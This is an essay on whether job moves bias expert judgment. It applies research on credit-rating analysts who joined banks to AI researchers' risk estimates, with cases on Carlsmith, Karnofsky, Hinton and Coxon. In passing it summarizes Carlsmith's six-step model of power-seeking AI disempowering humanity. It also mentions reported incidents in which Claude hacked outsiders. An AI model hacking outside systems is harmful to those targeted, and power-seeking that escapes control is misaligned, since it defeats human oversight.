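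None of this proves that anyone traded a rating for a job. Ben Lourie found a similar pattern among equity analysts, who in their last year became more favourable to their future employers and downgraded competitors. He told Chicago Booth that a company has little reason to hire someone who isn't bullish about it. On that account the causation is reversed, because the analyst comes to favour the company first, perhaps for poor reasons, and the job offer follows. The Cornaggias also have evidence that analysts can be too generous without a job in prospect. With Ryan Israelsen, they found that analysts gave higher ratings to municipal bonds from their home states, and that those who had moved away rated the bonds higher than those who still lived there. Kimberly Cornaggia attributes this to happy memories. A researcher who likes the people at a frontier lab could become less critical of it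 in the same way.

### The accuracy of everything an analyst rates

Kempf (2020), in *The job rating game*, asked whether analysts who leave for investment banks do worse work in general. She linked the careers of 245 Moody's analysts to 24,406 securitized debt ratings from 2000 to 2009. Banks create securitized debt by pooling loans such as mortgages and selling slices of the repayments. According to ProMarket, 67 of the analysts went to one of 20 major investment banks, 94 left for other employers, and 84 were still at Moody's in December 2015.

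Her measure of accuracy, as Kempf's 2017 draft defines it, is how far a rating later had to change:

inaccuracy(i,z,t) = (1/N) * sum over j of |R(j, t + 3 years) − R(j, t)|

Here j runs over the N securities of type z that analyst i rated in half-year t, on a scale from 1 (the best rating) to 21 (the worst). A separate surveillance team made the later ratings, so analysts could not protect their own records. The average change was 2.69 notches, but the median was zero, so at least half the ratings ended where they began while others fell sharply. Kempf compared analysts only with colleagues who rated the same type of security in the same half-year, because someone who rated mortgage securities just before the crash would otherwise look incompetent beside someone who rated car loan securities in a calm year.

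An analyst one standard deviation more accurate than their peers was 78% more likely to leave for a prestigious bank by the end of the next half-year, an increase of 5.5 percentage points on a base of 7%. This measure of accuracy relied on Moody's own surveillance team, so Kempf repeated the test with actual losses on the securities. The effect was similar in size, though the statistical evidence was marginal for losses over three years and stronger for losses over five.

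So far this is selection, since banks may simply pick the people who were good at the job already. To find out whether the hope of a bank job makes analysts better, Kempf started from a simple model in which an analyst chooses how much effort e to make:

C'(e) = p'(e) * V

C'(e) is the burden of a little more effort, p'(e) is how much that effort adds to the chance of getting a bank job, and V is what the job is worth to the analyst. The analyst works harder until C'(e) equals p'(e)V. When banks hire only a small share of analysts, most analysts are far below the hiring standard. If banks start hiring more, extra effort is more likely to get an analyst hired, so p' rises and analysts should work harder.

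Testing this means comparing the same analyst when their job prospects are good and when they are bad. But better work also improves an analyst's prospects, so Kempf used two kinds of change that the analyst hadn't caused: sudden increases in banks' demand for staff, and departures to investment banks by "connected" analysts, who had started at Moody's in the same calendar year but rated different types of securities. A former colleague at a bank can plausibly help an analyst get a job there, and the colleague's departure does not change which securities the analyst rates. By either method, a one-standard-deviation rise in the likelihood of moving to an underwriting bank (one that arranges and sells these securities) improved accuracy by 38% to 44%.

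The 2017 draft has an earlier version of the test based on demand. Kempf found 18 occasions when a major bank began underwriting a type of security it had not handled before. Analysts who rated that type were about as accurate as the comparison group before the bank entered, and 0.9 to 1.1 notches more accurate in the half-year it entered and the one after. The improvement was concentrated among analysts whose backgrounds made a switch to banking likely, such as those with little earlier work experience and no graduate degree. If the new bank had merely brought easier-to-rate securities, all of these analysts' accuracy should have improved.

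The estimate based on colleagues depends on their departures affecting an analyst's accuracy only through job prospects, which can't be fully checked with the data. Departures could also change morale, or how much the remaining analysts fear for their own careers. Good job prospects also don't make people more careful in every setting. Kecht and Schneider (2026), in *Bankers’ Outside Options and Financial Risk*, also used links between coworkers to measure job opportunities, and found that lending to riskier borrowers grew faster when bankers had better opportunities, which make dismissal less of a threat.

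### Why the two papers are compatible

Kempf also found favouritism in ratings tied to analysts' future employers, where Cornaggia and colleagues had looked for it. She measured an analyst's optimism by comparing Moody's rating of each security with the average of the S&P and Fitch ratings. General optimism did not help an analyst get hired, but optimism about a particular bank's securities made that bank more likely to hire the analyst soon afterwards. In the draft, this effect was about a quarter as large as that of accuracy. ProMarket reports that departing analysts also became less accurate about their future employers' securities just before they left.

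The papers' overall conclusions differ because they cover different ratings. Cornaggia and colleagues measured inflation in ratings of the company that hired the analyst, while Kempf measured accuracy over everything the analyst rated. Only 14 of the analysts who joined major banks had rated their new employer's securities in their last year at Moody's. Suppose an analyst rates 50 securities, two of them from a future employer. Favouritism adds one notch of error to each of those two, and ambition removes half a notch from each of the other 48. The analyst's average error falls by 0.44 notches, even though the two ratings of the future employer's securities are less accurate.

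Kempf thinks this explains much of the disagreement in revolving-door research. Studies limited to people who had dealt with their future employers tend to find favours, while studies of everyone who left tend to find that they did better work. The SEC study fits this pattern, since none of its lawyers joined a firm they had litigated against. People can also favour potential employers who never hire them. Chicago Booth describes research by Tabakovic and Wollmann on US patent examiners, who granted 10% to 16% more patents to companies they later joined. The examiners were also more generous to companies near their old universities, where they might have wanted to live. If credit analysts likewise favoured several companies they hoped to join, comparing their eventual employer's ratings with those of the other companies they rated would understate the inflation.

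AI risk estimates look more like the 2 securities than the 48. P(doom) concerns the whole industry, so nearly every estimate reflects on the researcher's future employer, and researchers have few unrelated estimates that could show their honesty. Claims about one lab's safety practices are a better match for a company's credit rating, and they can be compared with the researcher's claims about other labs. If a researcher becomes less critical of the lab they are about to join but not of its competitors, a general change of mind about AI can't explain the difference, though new information about that lab could.

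### Finding out who moved

*Revolving Rating Analysts and Ratings of Mortgage-Backed and Asset-Backed Securities* examines what happens after analysts move, using LinkedIn profiles to identify people who had rated securitized debt at a major agency and then gone to work for companies that issue it. The more former analysts an issuer employed, the more likely its new securities were to have inflated ratings compared with similarly rated ones. The link was stronger for complicated deals and for senior analysts. The result may reflect former analysts' knowledge of how to get a good rating from their old agency, which is separate from any favours they did before leaving.

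The study did not need employers to disclose anything, and the same approach would work for AI researchers, most of whom say publicly where they work. Kempf's way of using LinkedIn is the better one to copy. She took analysts' names from Moody's press releases about ratings, then looked up what each person did next, succeeding for 245 of 268. Her list therefore includes people who stayed and people who left unnoticed. An AI version could start with everyone who published on AI safety in a given year, or who answered a particular survey. Starting with well-known resignations would produce a list of people who left with a warning, so leaving would seem to be associated with alarm about AI risk.

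LinkedIn has gaps that matter more for AI than for banking. People write their own profiles, and a profile rarely shows a shareholding, a grant, or the date someone first applied for a job.

### What AI risk claims have and lack

Four things made the rating studies possible, and AI risk claims have them only in part.

| Requirement | Credit ratings | AI risk claims |
|---|---|---|
| Many comparable judgments | Thousands, on one scale | A few per person, often with different definitions |
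| A second rater of the same thing | Other agencies rate the same debt | Only if a non-mover answers the same question on the same date |
| A later outcome | Defaults and losses | None for catastrophe |
| Disclosed moves | SEC filings and LinkedIn | Employers usually, shareholdings and grants less often |

The nearest substitute for a second agency is a researcher who did not move. Comparing changes in the two people's opinions mostly removes any difference in how they define doom, as long as neither changes their definition. But the researcher who stayed may have read different papers from the one who moved, while two agencies rate a company from the same accounts, and the stayer's opinion also changes for private reasons.

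Averaging several non-movers helps, up to a point. Say that each person's estimate changes between the two dates by some amount unrelated to the move or to shared news, that these changes are independent, and that each has variance s². With one mover and n non-movers, the variance of the difference-in-differences is

s² + s²/n

With one non-mover this is 2s², and with ten it is 1.1s². It never falls below s², because the mover's opinion drifts too, and only adding more movers can reduce the effect of that drift. This is why Cornaggia and colleagues could detect an average difference of a fifth of a notch, while only a large change would be detectable in a single AI researcher's history. The best data would come from a survey in which the same people answered the same question every year, with each person's answers linked over time.

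A second rater also can't reveal a mistake that both raters make. Money and Banking reports that Moody's downgraded securitized products more than ten times as often as it upgraded them. Kempf's accurate analysts were therefore more accurate than their colleagues, but the agency as a whole had rated these products much too generously, as investors learned when the losses came. If AI researchers at labs and on grants all overestimate the risk, or all underestimate it, comparing movers with non-movers won't reveal the error, and no outcome has yet settled how likely a catastrophe is.

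The surveillance team's revisions gave Kempf a measure that was available before defaults, and she could check those revisions against losses. A panel that reassessed old P(doom) estimates would only add another opinion. Some narrower claims can be checked within a year or two, such as whether a model will reach a given score by a given date, or whether a lab will publish a safety test it has promised. An investigator could score movers' and non-movers' forecasts on such questions before and after a move. Bias in these forecasts would be good evidence that the job affects judgment, but unbiased forecasts of benchmark scores would be weak evidence about how the same person estimates the chance of extinction.

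## Joining a lab: Joe Carlsmith's move from Open Philanthropy to Anthropic

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, worked for almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that funds work on AI risk and is now called Coefficient Giving. In November 2025 he left for Anthropic to help write the document that describes how its AI model, Claude, should behave. Few movers have left a better record, since he published a numerical risk estimate long before the move, explained the move publicly when he made it, and disclosed many of the terms. That record still isn't enough to tell whether the job changed his views, and most of the obstacles would come up with anyone else who joined a lab.

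### From 5% to "double-digit"

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, divided the danger into six steps and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones had happened. By 2070:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that plan strategically and beat the best humans at tasks that bring power (65%).
2. There are strong incentives to build them (80%).
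3. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that do but still look attractive to deploy (40%).
4. Some deployed systems seek power and do more than a trillion dollars of damage (65%).
5. This grows until humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
6. That loss amounts to an existential catastrophe (95%).

The product is

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

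In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note saying "my estimate here has gone up, and is now at >10%." The note has no new figures for the six steps. His estimate had at least roughly doubled in 13 months with the same employer, so a similar rise after a job change would be poor evidence that the job had caused it.

Carlsmith gave his next figure on 3 November 2025, in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, the post that announced his move. He put a "significant (read: double-digit) probability" on AI companies' technology, Anthropic's included, ending humanity's whole future. He added that no one, including Anthropic, has an adequate plan for building superintelligence at a level of risk that a prudent civilization would accept. He wrote that the best available plan is to get lucky or have AI systems solve the problem for us, and that working it out in detail had made him more pessimistic.

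| Date | Carlsmith's position | Stated risk | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Open Philanthropy | about 5% | Catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 |
| May 2022 | Open Philanthropy | over 10% | The same |
| 3 November 2025 | Between the two jobs | "double-digit" | Destruction of humanity's future by this technology, with no date |
| Early 2026 | Anthropic | no overall figure in his main essay on slowing AI | – |

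When Carlsmith wrote the statement in the third row, he had left Open Philanthropy the previous Friday and was due to start at Anthropic in mid-November. The statement also covers more than the one in the second row, since it has no deadline and includes disasters that don't involve AI systems seeking power. Comparing the two rows therefore doesn't show whether his view stayed the same after the move.

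The bigger problem is that "double-digit" covers everything from 10% to 99%, so it can hide large changes in a person's estimate and exaggerate small ones near 10%. Someone who goes from 60% to 12% can truthfully use the word both times, despite a drop of 48 points (2.4 in log-odds). Someone who goes from 9% to 11% has to change the wording after a rise of only 2 points (0.2 in log-odds).

Carlsmith could make a change in his overall risk estimate easier to assess by answering his own 2021 questions again. If what he saw at Anthropic persuaded him that safe systems are easier to build than he had thought, and he cut his probability for the third step from 40% to 20%, the total would halve and readers could see which belief was responsible. Researchers outside the company could then judge whether the published evidence supports that particular change, which is hard to do if they see only a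 change from one double-digit total to another.

Keeping a double-digit risk estimate at Anthropic also doesn't take much independence. Fortune (2026) reported that after a colleague resigned in September 2026, Evan Hubinger, the company's alignment science lead, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He also said that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another research team there, wrote that more senior employees worry more. If the job puts pressure on Carlsmith, his overall risk estimate is probably the last thing it would change, because calls for laws that would stop Anthropic's work, or criticism of its conduct, could harm the company far more.

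### The terms of the job

Carlsmith was worried about restrictions on his writing, so he settled the rules before he started. Anthropic has to approve what he publishes about his work there, such as the design of Claude's specification. He can write what he likes about everything else, including AI, as long as he makes clear that he speaks only for himself, but he keeps the communications staff informally up to date on the AI-related pieces he is planning. He showed the November post to the communications staff of both employers before publishing it.

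These terms are light compared with the non-disparagement agreements that some departing lab employees have signed. (Anthropic used to have secret ones, which Carlsmith calls bad in his post.) But the approval rule applies to the subject he will know best. The informal notice gives nobody a veto, but it lets the company learn of an awkward essay while he can still drop it. Because Anthropic saw the November post in advance, even this baseline isn't wholly independent of his new employer. It is hard to believe that the company toned it down much, since Carlsmith gives a serious chance in it that Anthropic itself will cause human extinction or disempowerment, or play an important part in it.

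Carlsmith named more possible distortions than most critics do. He expected friction from informal social pressure as well as from written rules. He also thought that he would be busy, and that the public might treat a lab employee's opinions differently, in ways that would discourage him from speaking about a subject at all. If he could not do roughly the public writing he wanted, he would consider that a strong reason to leave.

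Carlsmith also worried that joining could distort his beliefs, since a company can be an echo chamber and he considers people "quite epistemically permeable." His protection is that he had published many of his core views before joining and intends to stay in touch with people who disagree with them. But he declined to promise that his views would never move closer to his colleagues', because he saw no strong reason to distrust his future conclusions. That seems reasonable, but if his published views did move closer, an outside investigator couldn't tell from that change alone whether he had learned from well-informed colleagues or absorbed the opinions of an echo chamber.

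The equity drew the sharpest response. Carlsmith had written that he would try to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave or see the shares lose value, but that some risk of distorted incentives remained. (He already had a financial interest in the industry while at Open Philanthropy, through publicly traded AI-related stocks.) A commenter objected that, as a basic precaution, someone who evaluates Claude's character should not stand to lose a fortune if they find that further training or deployment is unsafe. Carlsmith replied that the conflict was real and that refusing the equity would remove much of it. He said he would still accept it for now, partly for what he could give away and partly for non-altruistic reasons such as security, freedom in later career choices and perhaps having children. He might give it up later if his role or his view of the downsides changed.

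Another Anthropic employee said that the value of their equity hardly affected their judgment, and that their social environment and stable, high-status job biased them more. Someone replied that people aren't aware of everything that influences them. The employee may well be right, which would be a problem for research on people who change jobs, because an investigator can sometimes find out how many shares a person owns but can't measure how much they want their colleagues' approval.

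Other commenters disagreed about how the shares affect his credibility. One suggested that a warning is more convincing from someone who would lose money if people acted on it. Another thought such a warning might convince people inside the company, where everyone knows what the equity is worth to them, but not people outside it, many of whom believe that talk of extinction is good for business.

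The stakes have probably grown since then. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the company has now filed the form US law requires before a public sale of shares. Employees can sell listed shares far more easily than private ones, and can check their value daily.

### What he has written since

Carlsmith's fullest statement on slowing AI since he joined Anthropic is an essay from early 2026, which was still the newest item on his page at the forum LessWrong at the end of May. It is the tenth in a series on solving the alignment problem, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend. He published eight of the ten essays before he took the job. Anthropic can't have given him the topic, because in the third essay, from March 2025, he already listed "capability restraint", his term for slowing or halting frontier AI development, among the main factors in safety.

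In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith takes positions that an industry advocate would be unlikely to take. He thinks it reasonable to make it illegal for a company to proceed with dangerous development until a neutral third party certifies that it has met clear safety standards, which he notes is vastly more than companies have to do now. He also argues against the excuse that rivals will build the technology anyway. In his example, a country expects a 50% chance of extinction if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. The country does better to rush if its rival is rushing, but if the rival holds back, rushing adds 40 percentage points of extinction risk, which may outweigh any likely advantage. Mutual restraint can then last without enforcement, provided each side sees the risk and expects the other to hold back.

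Carlsmith defends longer delays to superintelligence than the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had argued that the interests of people now alive justify only a fairly short one. Each year without safe superintelligence, people go on dying and other catastrophes remain possible. Carlsmith puts the risk of death at about 0.75% a year per person and the risk of another catastrophe at about 0.1% a year for civilization. Another year of delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk from misaligned AI by more than that, so a cut of somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point would be enough. He thinks this is easy to achieve for several years, though maybe not for decades.

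He gives his reservations much more space than he did in November. He worries that an international halt would concentrate power in one project or coalition and give up ground to authoritarian governments. He also doubts that a halt could last. If the computing power needed for a given level of performance keeps halving every eight months, a rogue developer with a tenth of a paused leader's computing power would catch up in a little over two years. He warns that such drawbacks could outweigh the benefits of particular schemes even while significant misalignment risk remains, and he thinks that never building superintelligence would be a serious mistake.

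Carlsmith's essay would probably score as softer in emphasis than his November post, but he wrote the two for different purposes. In the post, he wrote that a wiser and better coordinated world would not allow any company, including Anthropic, to develop superintelligence given current knowledge. In the essay, he wrote that such a civilization would probably use quite a lot of restraint, for years at least. These positions are close, and he had already rejected in the post the view that safety researchers should work only on restraint. The post explains a career decision to people who might disapprove of it, whereas the essay assesses a policy and so has to address its drawbacks. A fair test would compare the essay with a policy analysis of the same length that he wrote at Open Philanthropy.

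The contrast is stronger on the subject of Anthropic itself. In a long footnote to the November post, Carlsmith responded to complaints about the company. He wrote that it would have been bad if Anthropic had broken any commitment not to push the frontier of AI capabilities, that its researchers had helped to accelerate those capabilities, and that he would judge reports of groupthink and overconfidence once he had seen the culture up close. He thought he was substantially more worried about misalignment than the typical person there. The essay doesn't seem to criticize Anthropic by name, but in it Carlsmith does disagree with the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He cites Amodei's proposal that a coalition of democracies gain military superiority through AI and bring other countries into its order, and elsewhere he lists plans that rely on AI-powered military dominance by one coalition,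 "even a democratic one," among his central concerns. In a talk to law students in March 2026, he named Anthropic among the companies that might abuse the power AI gives them, but the constitution he helped write for Claude makes the same point, so he was restating company policy.

Carlsmith's silence about a dispute at Anthropic is evidence only if the dispute had begun when he wrote his essay. Mowshowitz goes through complaints that a critic, Nathan Calvin, has made against the company. They include a revised safety policy that drops its unilateral commitment to slow or stop, a draft bill that would override parts of state law, and a letter to Congress, later walked back, that blamed misconfiguration for incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders. Anthropic revised the policy in February 2026, within about a month before or after the essay, and the other two disputes came later, so the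 essay can't show how Carlsmith responds to trouble at his own employer. What he writes about these disputes, if anything, would be more informative than another probability estimate.

His output has also fallen. Carlsmith posted 16 items on the Effective Altruism Forum between mid-November 2024 and the end of September 2025, including transcripts of talks. In his first four months at Anthropic he posted three, about half the earlier rate. A demanding new job is the obvious explanation, and he had predicted as much. Whatever the reason, someone studying his public statements would have fewer from after the move than from before it.

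### One interest for another

The move ended one possible source of bias about two weeks before it began another. Open Philanthropy had paid Carlsmith to join, and eventually lead, a team that examined the beliefs behind its own grants, and "AI bad" was one of the hypotheses on the team's early list. His case therefore has the weakness of any move from a foundation to a lab, which is that several effects of money could be at work at once. Let G be the amount by which the old job had raised his stated risk, L the amount by which lab pay lowers it, and A the amount by which the lab's interest in alarm raises it. Then, leaving aside news and second thoughts,

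change = −G − L + A

If the estimate did not change, G, L and A could all be zero, but they could also be 4, 6 and 10 respectively. A fall of 10 points could mean that G was 10 and the others were zero, so the new estimate is undistorted, or equally that L was 10 and the others were zero, so the old estimate was undistorted.

Two of his former teammates, Tom Davidson and Lukas Finnveden, would make unusually close comparisons because they had spent years on the same questions as Carlsmith, in the same discussions. Davidson left for Forethought in early 2025 and Finnveden for Redwood Research that summer; both are research nonprofits. If all three had answered the 2021 questions before leaving and again a year later, subtracting the teammates' changes from Carlsmith's would remove much of the effect of shared news. It wouldn't separate G from L and A, because the teammates presumably still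 depend on philanthropic money. Separating them would require someone who left the foundation for a job funded by neither donors worried about AI risk nor an AI company, such as a permanent university post.

The new job may have had more influence on Carlsmith's view of whether Anthropic does more good than harm. In a November post, he said that it probably does, though he was less sure than he would like and didn't think his decision depended on it. One reader thought he must be rationalizing, because the post made a complete case against working at Anthropic and then reached the opposite conclusion. Another replied that Carlsmith simply weighed the arguments differently. The post can't settle this, because he wrote it after choosing the job. A dated record of his opinion of the company from before he considered working there would help.

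### Holden Karnofsky

Holden Karnofsky helped to found and run Open Philanthropy, moved to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, and then joined Anthropic. In 2022 he argued against confidently putting the risk of AI catastrophe below 10% or above 90%. His estimate could have moved from one end of that range to the other since then without contradicting his argument.

In a July 2025 interview, Rob Wiblin asked Karnofsky, who had by then joined Anthropic, at what level of capability the company would halt development. Karnofsky answered only for himself and said that capability alone wouldn't decide it. If a system could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to, he would want no part in building it. If nobody could tell what it wanted, his answer would depend on what a pause could achieve, especially whether governments and other companies would take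 the announcement seriously or dismiss it and carry on. Someone could give this answer whether they put the risk at 15% or 85%. The 2022 statement is about how likely a catastrophe is, and the interview answer is about when to stop, so comparing them can't show a change in view.

Karnofsky's move has one advantage over Carlsmith's as a natural experiment, because he spent time at Carnegie between Open Philanthropy and Anthropic. A risk estimate from that period could in principle separate the effect of leaving Open Philanthropy from the effect of joining Anthropic. But Karnofsky was already married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, while he worked at Open Philanthropy, so his family had a stake in the company before he made either move.

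## Resigning to warn the public: Geoffrey Hinton and Jacob Coxon

Some researchers leave frontier labs to warn people about AI, and they usually sound more alarmed after leaving. This is what we would expect if lab pay rewards reassurance. But a person who resigns over a danger was presumably already worried about it, so the resignation can't have caused all of the worry. Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023, said enough beforehand to establish part of the order of events, but Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in 2026, had said almost nothing in public.

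### Hinton at Google and afterwards

Hinton did much of the neural network research that modern AI is built on, and later won a Nobel Prize. He joined Google in 2013. At a meeting in London that The New Yorker described in November 2015, he said that the powerful AI under discussion would arrive no sooner than 2070. Asked whether people could control such a system, he replied that less intelligent things do not have a good record of controlling more intelligent ones.

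In March 2023, while still at Google, Hinton told CBS News that he had until recently expected general-purpose AI in 20 to 50 years and now thought it might take 20 or less. He also said it was not inconceivable that AI would wipe out humanity. He gave Google notice in April, and The New York Times published his reasons on 1 May. Lichtenberg (2026) recounts in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that Hinton left so that he could speak freely about the risk.

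Hinton said two things had changed his mind. Language models had begun to do things he had thought were far off, such as explaining why a joke is funny. He had also concluded that digital networks have an advantage over brains. Thousands of copies of one model can each study different data and then pool what they learn by combining the changes to their internal settings, whereas people can only share knowledge slowly, through language.

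| Date | Position | What Hinton said |
|---|---|---|
| November 2015 | Google | Powerful AI no sooner than 2070, and hard to control |
| March 2023 | Google | Perhaps 20 years or less, and human extinction "not inconceivable" |
| May 2023 | Just resigned | No longer thinks it is 30 to 50 years away |
| June 2024 | No lab job | Over 50% on his own impression, 10–20% after weighing others' views |
| December 2024 | No lab job | 10–20% for human extinction within 30 years |

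Hinton had thus had doubts about control for more than seven years when he resigned. In early 2023 he began to expect the problem sooner, and that change can raise a risk estimate by itself. Suppose someone sees a 20% chance of superhuman AI by 2050 and a 30% chance that it would lead to catastrophe. Their estimate of the risk by 2050 is 0.20 × 0.30, or 6%. If they raise the first probability to 70% but still think superhuman AI is just as dangerous, the estimate becomes 0.70 × 0.30, or 21%.

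This change came before Hinton resigned, while the percentages in the table came more than a year after. He doesn't seem to have given a percentage while at Google, so nobody can calculate how much his P(doom) changed when he left. Lichtenberg puts the 10–20% estimate in the May 2023 interview, but its best-documented source is a June 2024 question-and-answer session with METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. An estimate from the week he resigned would nearly serve as a baseline, but by June 2024 he had seen another year of new models and spent that year arguing about them in public.

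Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton, also became publicly alarmed in 2023, but he kept his academic post in Montreal. That July, he put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at about 20%. His case makes the rapid AI progress of those months a better explanation of Hinton's alarm than his departure from Google. That progress doesn't fully explain who became alarmed, because Yann LeCun, who also shared the award and was then at Meta, saw it too and stayed dismissive.

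### Two estimates from one person

In June 2024, Hinton's own estimate of the risk was at least 30 percentage points (1.4 in log-odds) higher than his estimate after allowing for the opinions of people who see less risk. Someone studying his views could mistake this gap for a change of mind, as with the two readings of a question in Bensinger's survey.

The blended figure can also understate a real change. Suppose a researcher's own impression is 50%, other experts average 5%, and the researcher averages the two in log-odds with equal weight, which gives about 19%. If a new job lowers the researcher's own impression to 30% while everyone else stays at 5%, the blended estimate falls only to 13%, a drop of 6 points instead of 20. (Hinton did not describe a formula like this, though the 19% happens to fall in his range.) Deferring to others is often sensible, but a before-and-after study should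 record the researcher's own impression as well as the blended estimate, since a job is more likely to affect that impression than the average opinion of the field.

### What Coxon said

Coxon, who was 27, announced his resignation on X on Tuesday 8 September 2026, though *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) gives the day as Monday. He had spent three years, nearly all of them at OpenAI, on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text, images and code. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had been at Anthropic for only four months.

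He accused both OpenAI and Anthropic of acting irresponsibly and of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence." Financial Express (2026) reports that he thought many people at OpenAI had not grasped what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff had, but believed they must reach superintelligence first because nobody else would behave responsibly. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but feared it would have to cut corners later. This fits awkwardly with his charge of irresponsibility unless he meant that joining the race is itself irresponsible, which is how most of the thread reads. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* notes that he called the labs' safety work inadequate to the pressure on it, not fake.

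Coxon gave no probability in the thread. His most quoted claim, that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, is about his colleagues' beliefs. So even if all his earlier opinions were known, the announcement would provide no figure to compare them with.

Coxon seems to have made no public statement of his views before he resigned. According to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, he barely had an online footprint, and friends had not thought him especially likely to quit over ethics. Will DePue, a former colleague, called him a "normal researcher" with the usual concerns. The account of his earlier views comes from interviews after he left. He had read Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* at school. At OpenAI he worried about AI that could exceed human abilities, but he assumed that governments would slow development if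 they had to. A friend remembers urging him to give up pretraining because it could be dangerous for the world, but he carried on with it.

People tend to remember their old opinions as closer to their present ones than they were. That should make Coxon overstate how worried he used to be, so his admission that he expected governments to cope is more believable than a claim that he had always been worried. The friend's memory is even better evidence, though it has no date. Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* (2026) adds one dated action, a transfer from model training to safety research about a week before he resigned, which suggests that his concern was rising before he left. The Bhutanese's *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*, a reprint of an interview with TIME, also describes a gradual change. He left because he had concluded that progress was speeding up and that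 nobody had it under control, not because of any single breakthrough.

The outline of Coxon's finances is unusually clear. He left Anthropic two months before any of his shares would have vested, and told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from a higher valuation. That makes it hard to dismiss his warning as advertising for Anthropic. But he still holds shares in OpenAI. NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro* reports that at a later event at Stanford University he agreed that they were "blood money" and said he was keeping them because he liked money. His criticism of OpenAI at least shows that owning shares doesn't reliably keep people quiet.

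He also said at Stanford that he wasn't sure he had been right to leave, that he might have had more impact by staying to do safety research, and that he might go back to a lab. These doubts are about where he would be most useful. He could return to Anthropic without thinking AI is any safer, so someone scoring his statements for alarm would be wrong to count them as a retreat.

### What senior staff say in private

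Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes Coxon as writing that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear to him privately. If he is right, public risk estimates from people at the labs understate what they believe, especially when they come from the people journalists quote most.

Samuel Marks wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees worry more, which supports half of this claim, but he did not say that they tone down their worries in public. Some of them could hardly do so, since Amodei had said in September 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going really badly. If they do soften their views in public, they may change their tone more than the figures they give.

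Outsiders can't check private conversations, and Coxon may have talked mostly with colleagues who shared his fears. An anonymous survey of lab staff, broken down by seniority, would be a decent test. If senior staff gave an average risk estimate of 30% anonymously and 15% on the record, the gap would show how much they understate their estimates in public, without anyone having to reveal what a particular person had said.

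### When the concern causes the exit

Resignations in protest are especially prone to reverse causation, in which a change of view causes the move. The dates of a researcher's statements can sometimes reveal this.

In this invented timeline, three researchers leave their labs on 30 June. The figures are the risk each states in public.

| Month | A: concern rises, then exit | B: exit, then concern rises | C: concern rises, but silently until exit |
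|---|---|---|---|
| January | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| March | 18% | 10% | 10% |
| May | 26% | 10% | 10% |
| June | 30% | 10% | 10% |
| July | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Next January | 30% | 30% | 30% |

The June and July statements show that A's estimate did not change on leaving the lab. Someone with only the two January statements would miss this, because the estimate rises by 20 points between them in all three cases, and might conclude that leaving a lab makes people more alarmed.

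A comparison group doesn't solve the problem. If colleagues who stayed went from 10% to 12% over the year, subtracting their 2-point rise removes the effect of news that everyone received. For A, nearly all of the remaining 18 points reflect the private change of mind that led to the resignation. The parallel-trends assumption fails because the people whose concern rises fastest are the ones who leave.

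Monthly statements are needed because the rise can be quick. A's estimate climbs by 4 points a month. If the last statement before the exit is no more than a month old, the comparison overstates the departure's effect by at most 4 points. The error can reach 12 points with quarterly statements and the full 20 with yearly ones. Most researchers publicly state a probability once every few years, if ever.

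Even a clear rise in concern before the exit doesn't prove that leaving had no effect. A's concern might have kept rising by 4 points a month if A had stayed, in which case leaving stopped the increase. The announcement date is also often the wrong one to use, because someone who decides in April to leave in June may start speaking more freely in April. SEC lawyers may similarly have changed their behaviour with a later job in mind. Hinton's CBS interview came before he gave notice, but he may already have decided to leave.

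C is the hardest case. C's private concern rose just as A's did, but C didn't express it publicly because of the job. C's public record is therefore identical to B's, even though leaving changed B's belief and only revealed C's. More frequent public statements wouldn't distinguish the two cases, but dated private evidence could, such as emails, anonymous survey answers that the researcher later identifies as their own, or monthly estimates left with a third party to open after the researcher has left.

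Hinton's change of view on how soon powerful AI will arrive seems to fit A best, since he announced it while still at Google. His view of how dangerous it is may fit C better, because he said he was leaving in order to speak freely. Coxon's public record fits B and C equally well. His transfer to safety work and his friend's recollection point towards C, but nothing shows that his job kept him quiet, and he may just not have wanted to post.

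A list of resignations drawn from the news will also depend on the political mood, and the people on it will have far more statements from after they left than from before. Lichtenberg reports that Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026 with a warning that "the world is in peril," received about 1 million views, compared with Coxon's 100 million. Lichtenberg attributes much of the difference to public opinion turning against data centres in between, and to the way a post spreads once it is already popular. Reporters had no reason to ask Coxon about extinction before September 2026, and within days he was talking to several news organisations.

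### Evan Hubinger, who stayed

Within a day of Coxon's resignation post, Evan Hubinger replied to him, estimating a more than 10% chance that AI kills all humans within a decade. Hubinger said that Coxon was correct, and that Anthropic was trying its best but was not clearly on track to have a plan for aligning superintelligence. In a follow-up quoted by Financial Express, he said that the risk from present models is low and that he is worried about superintelligence arising from AI systems that improve themselves.

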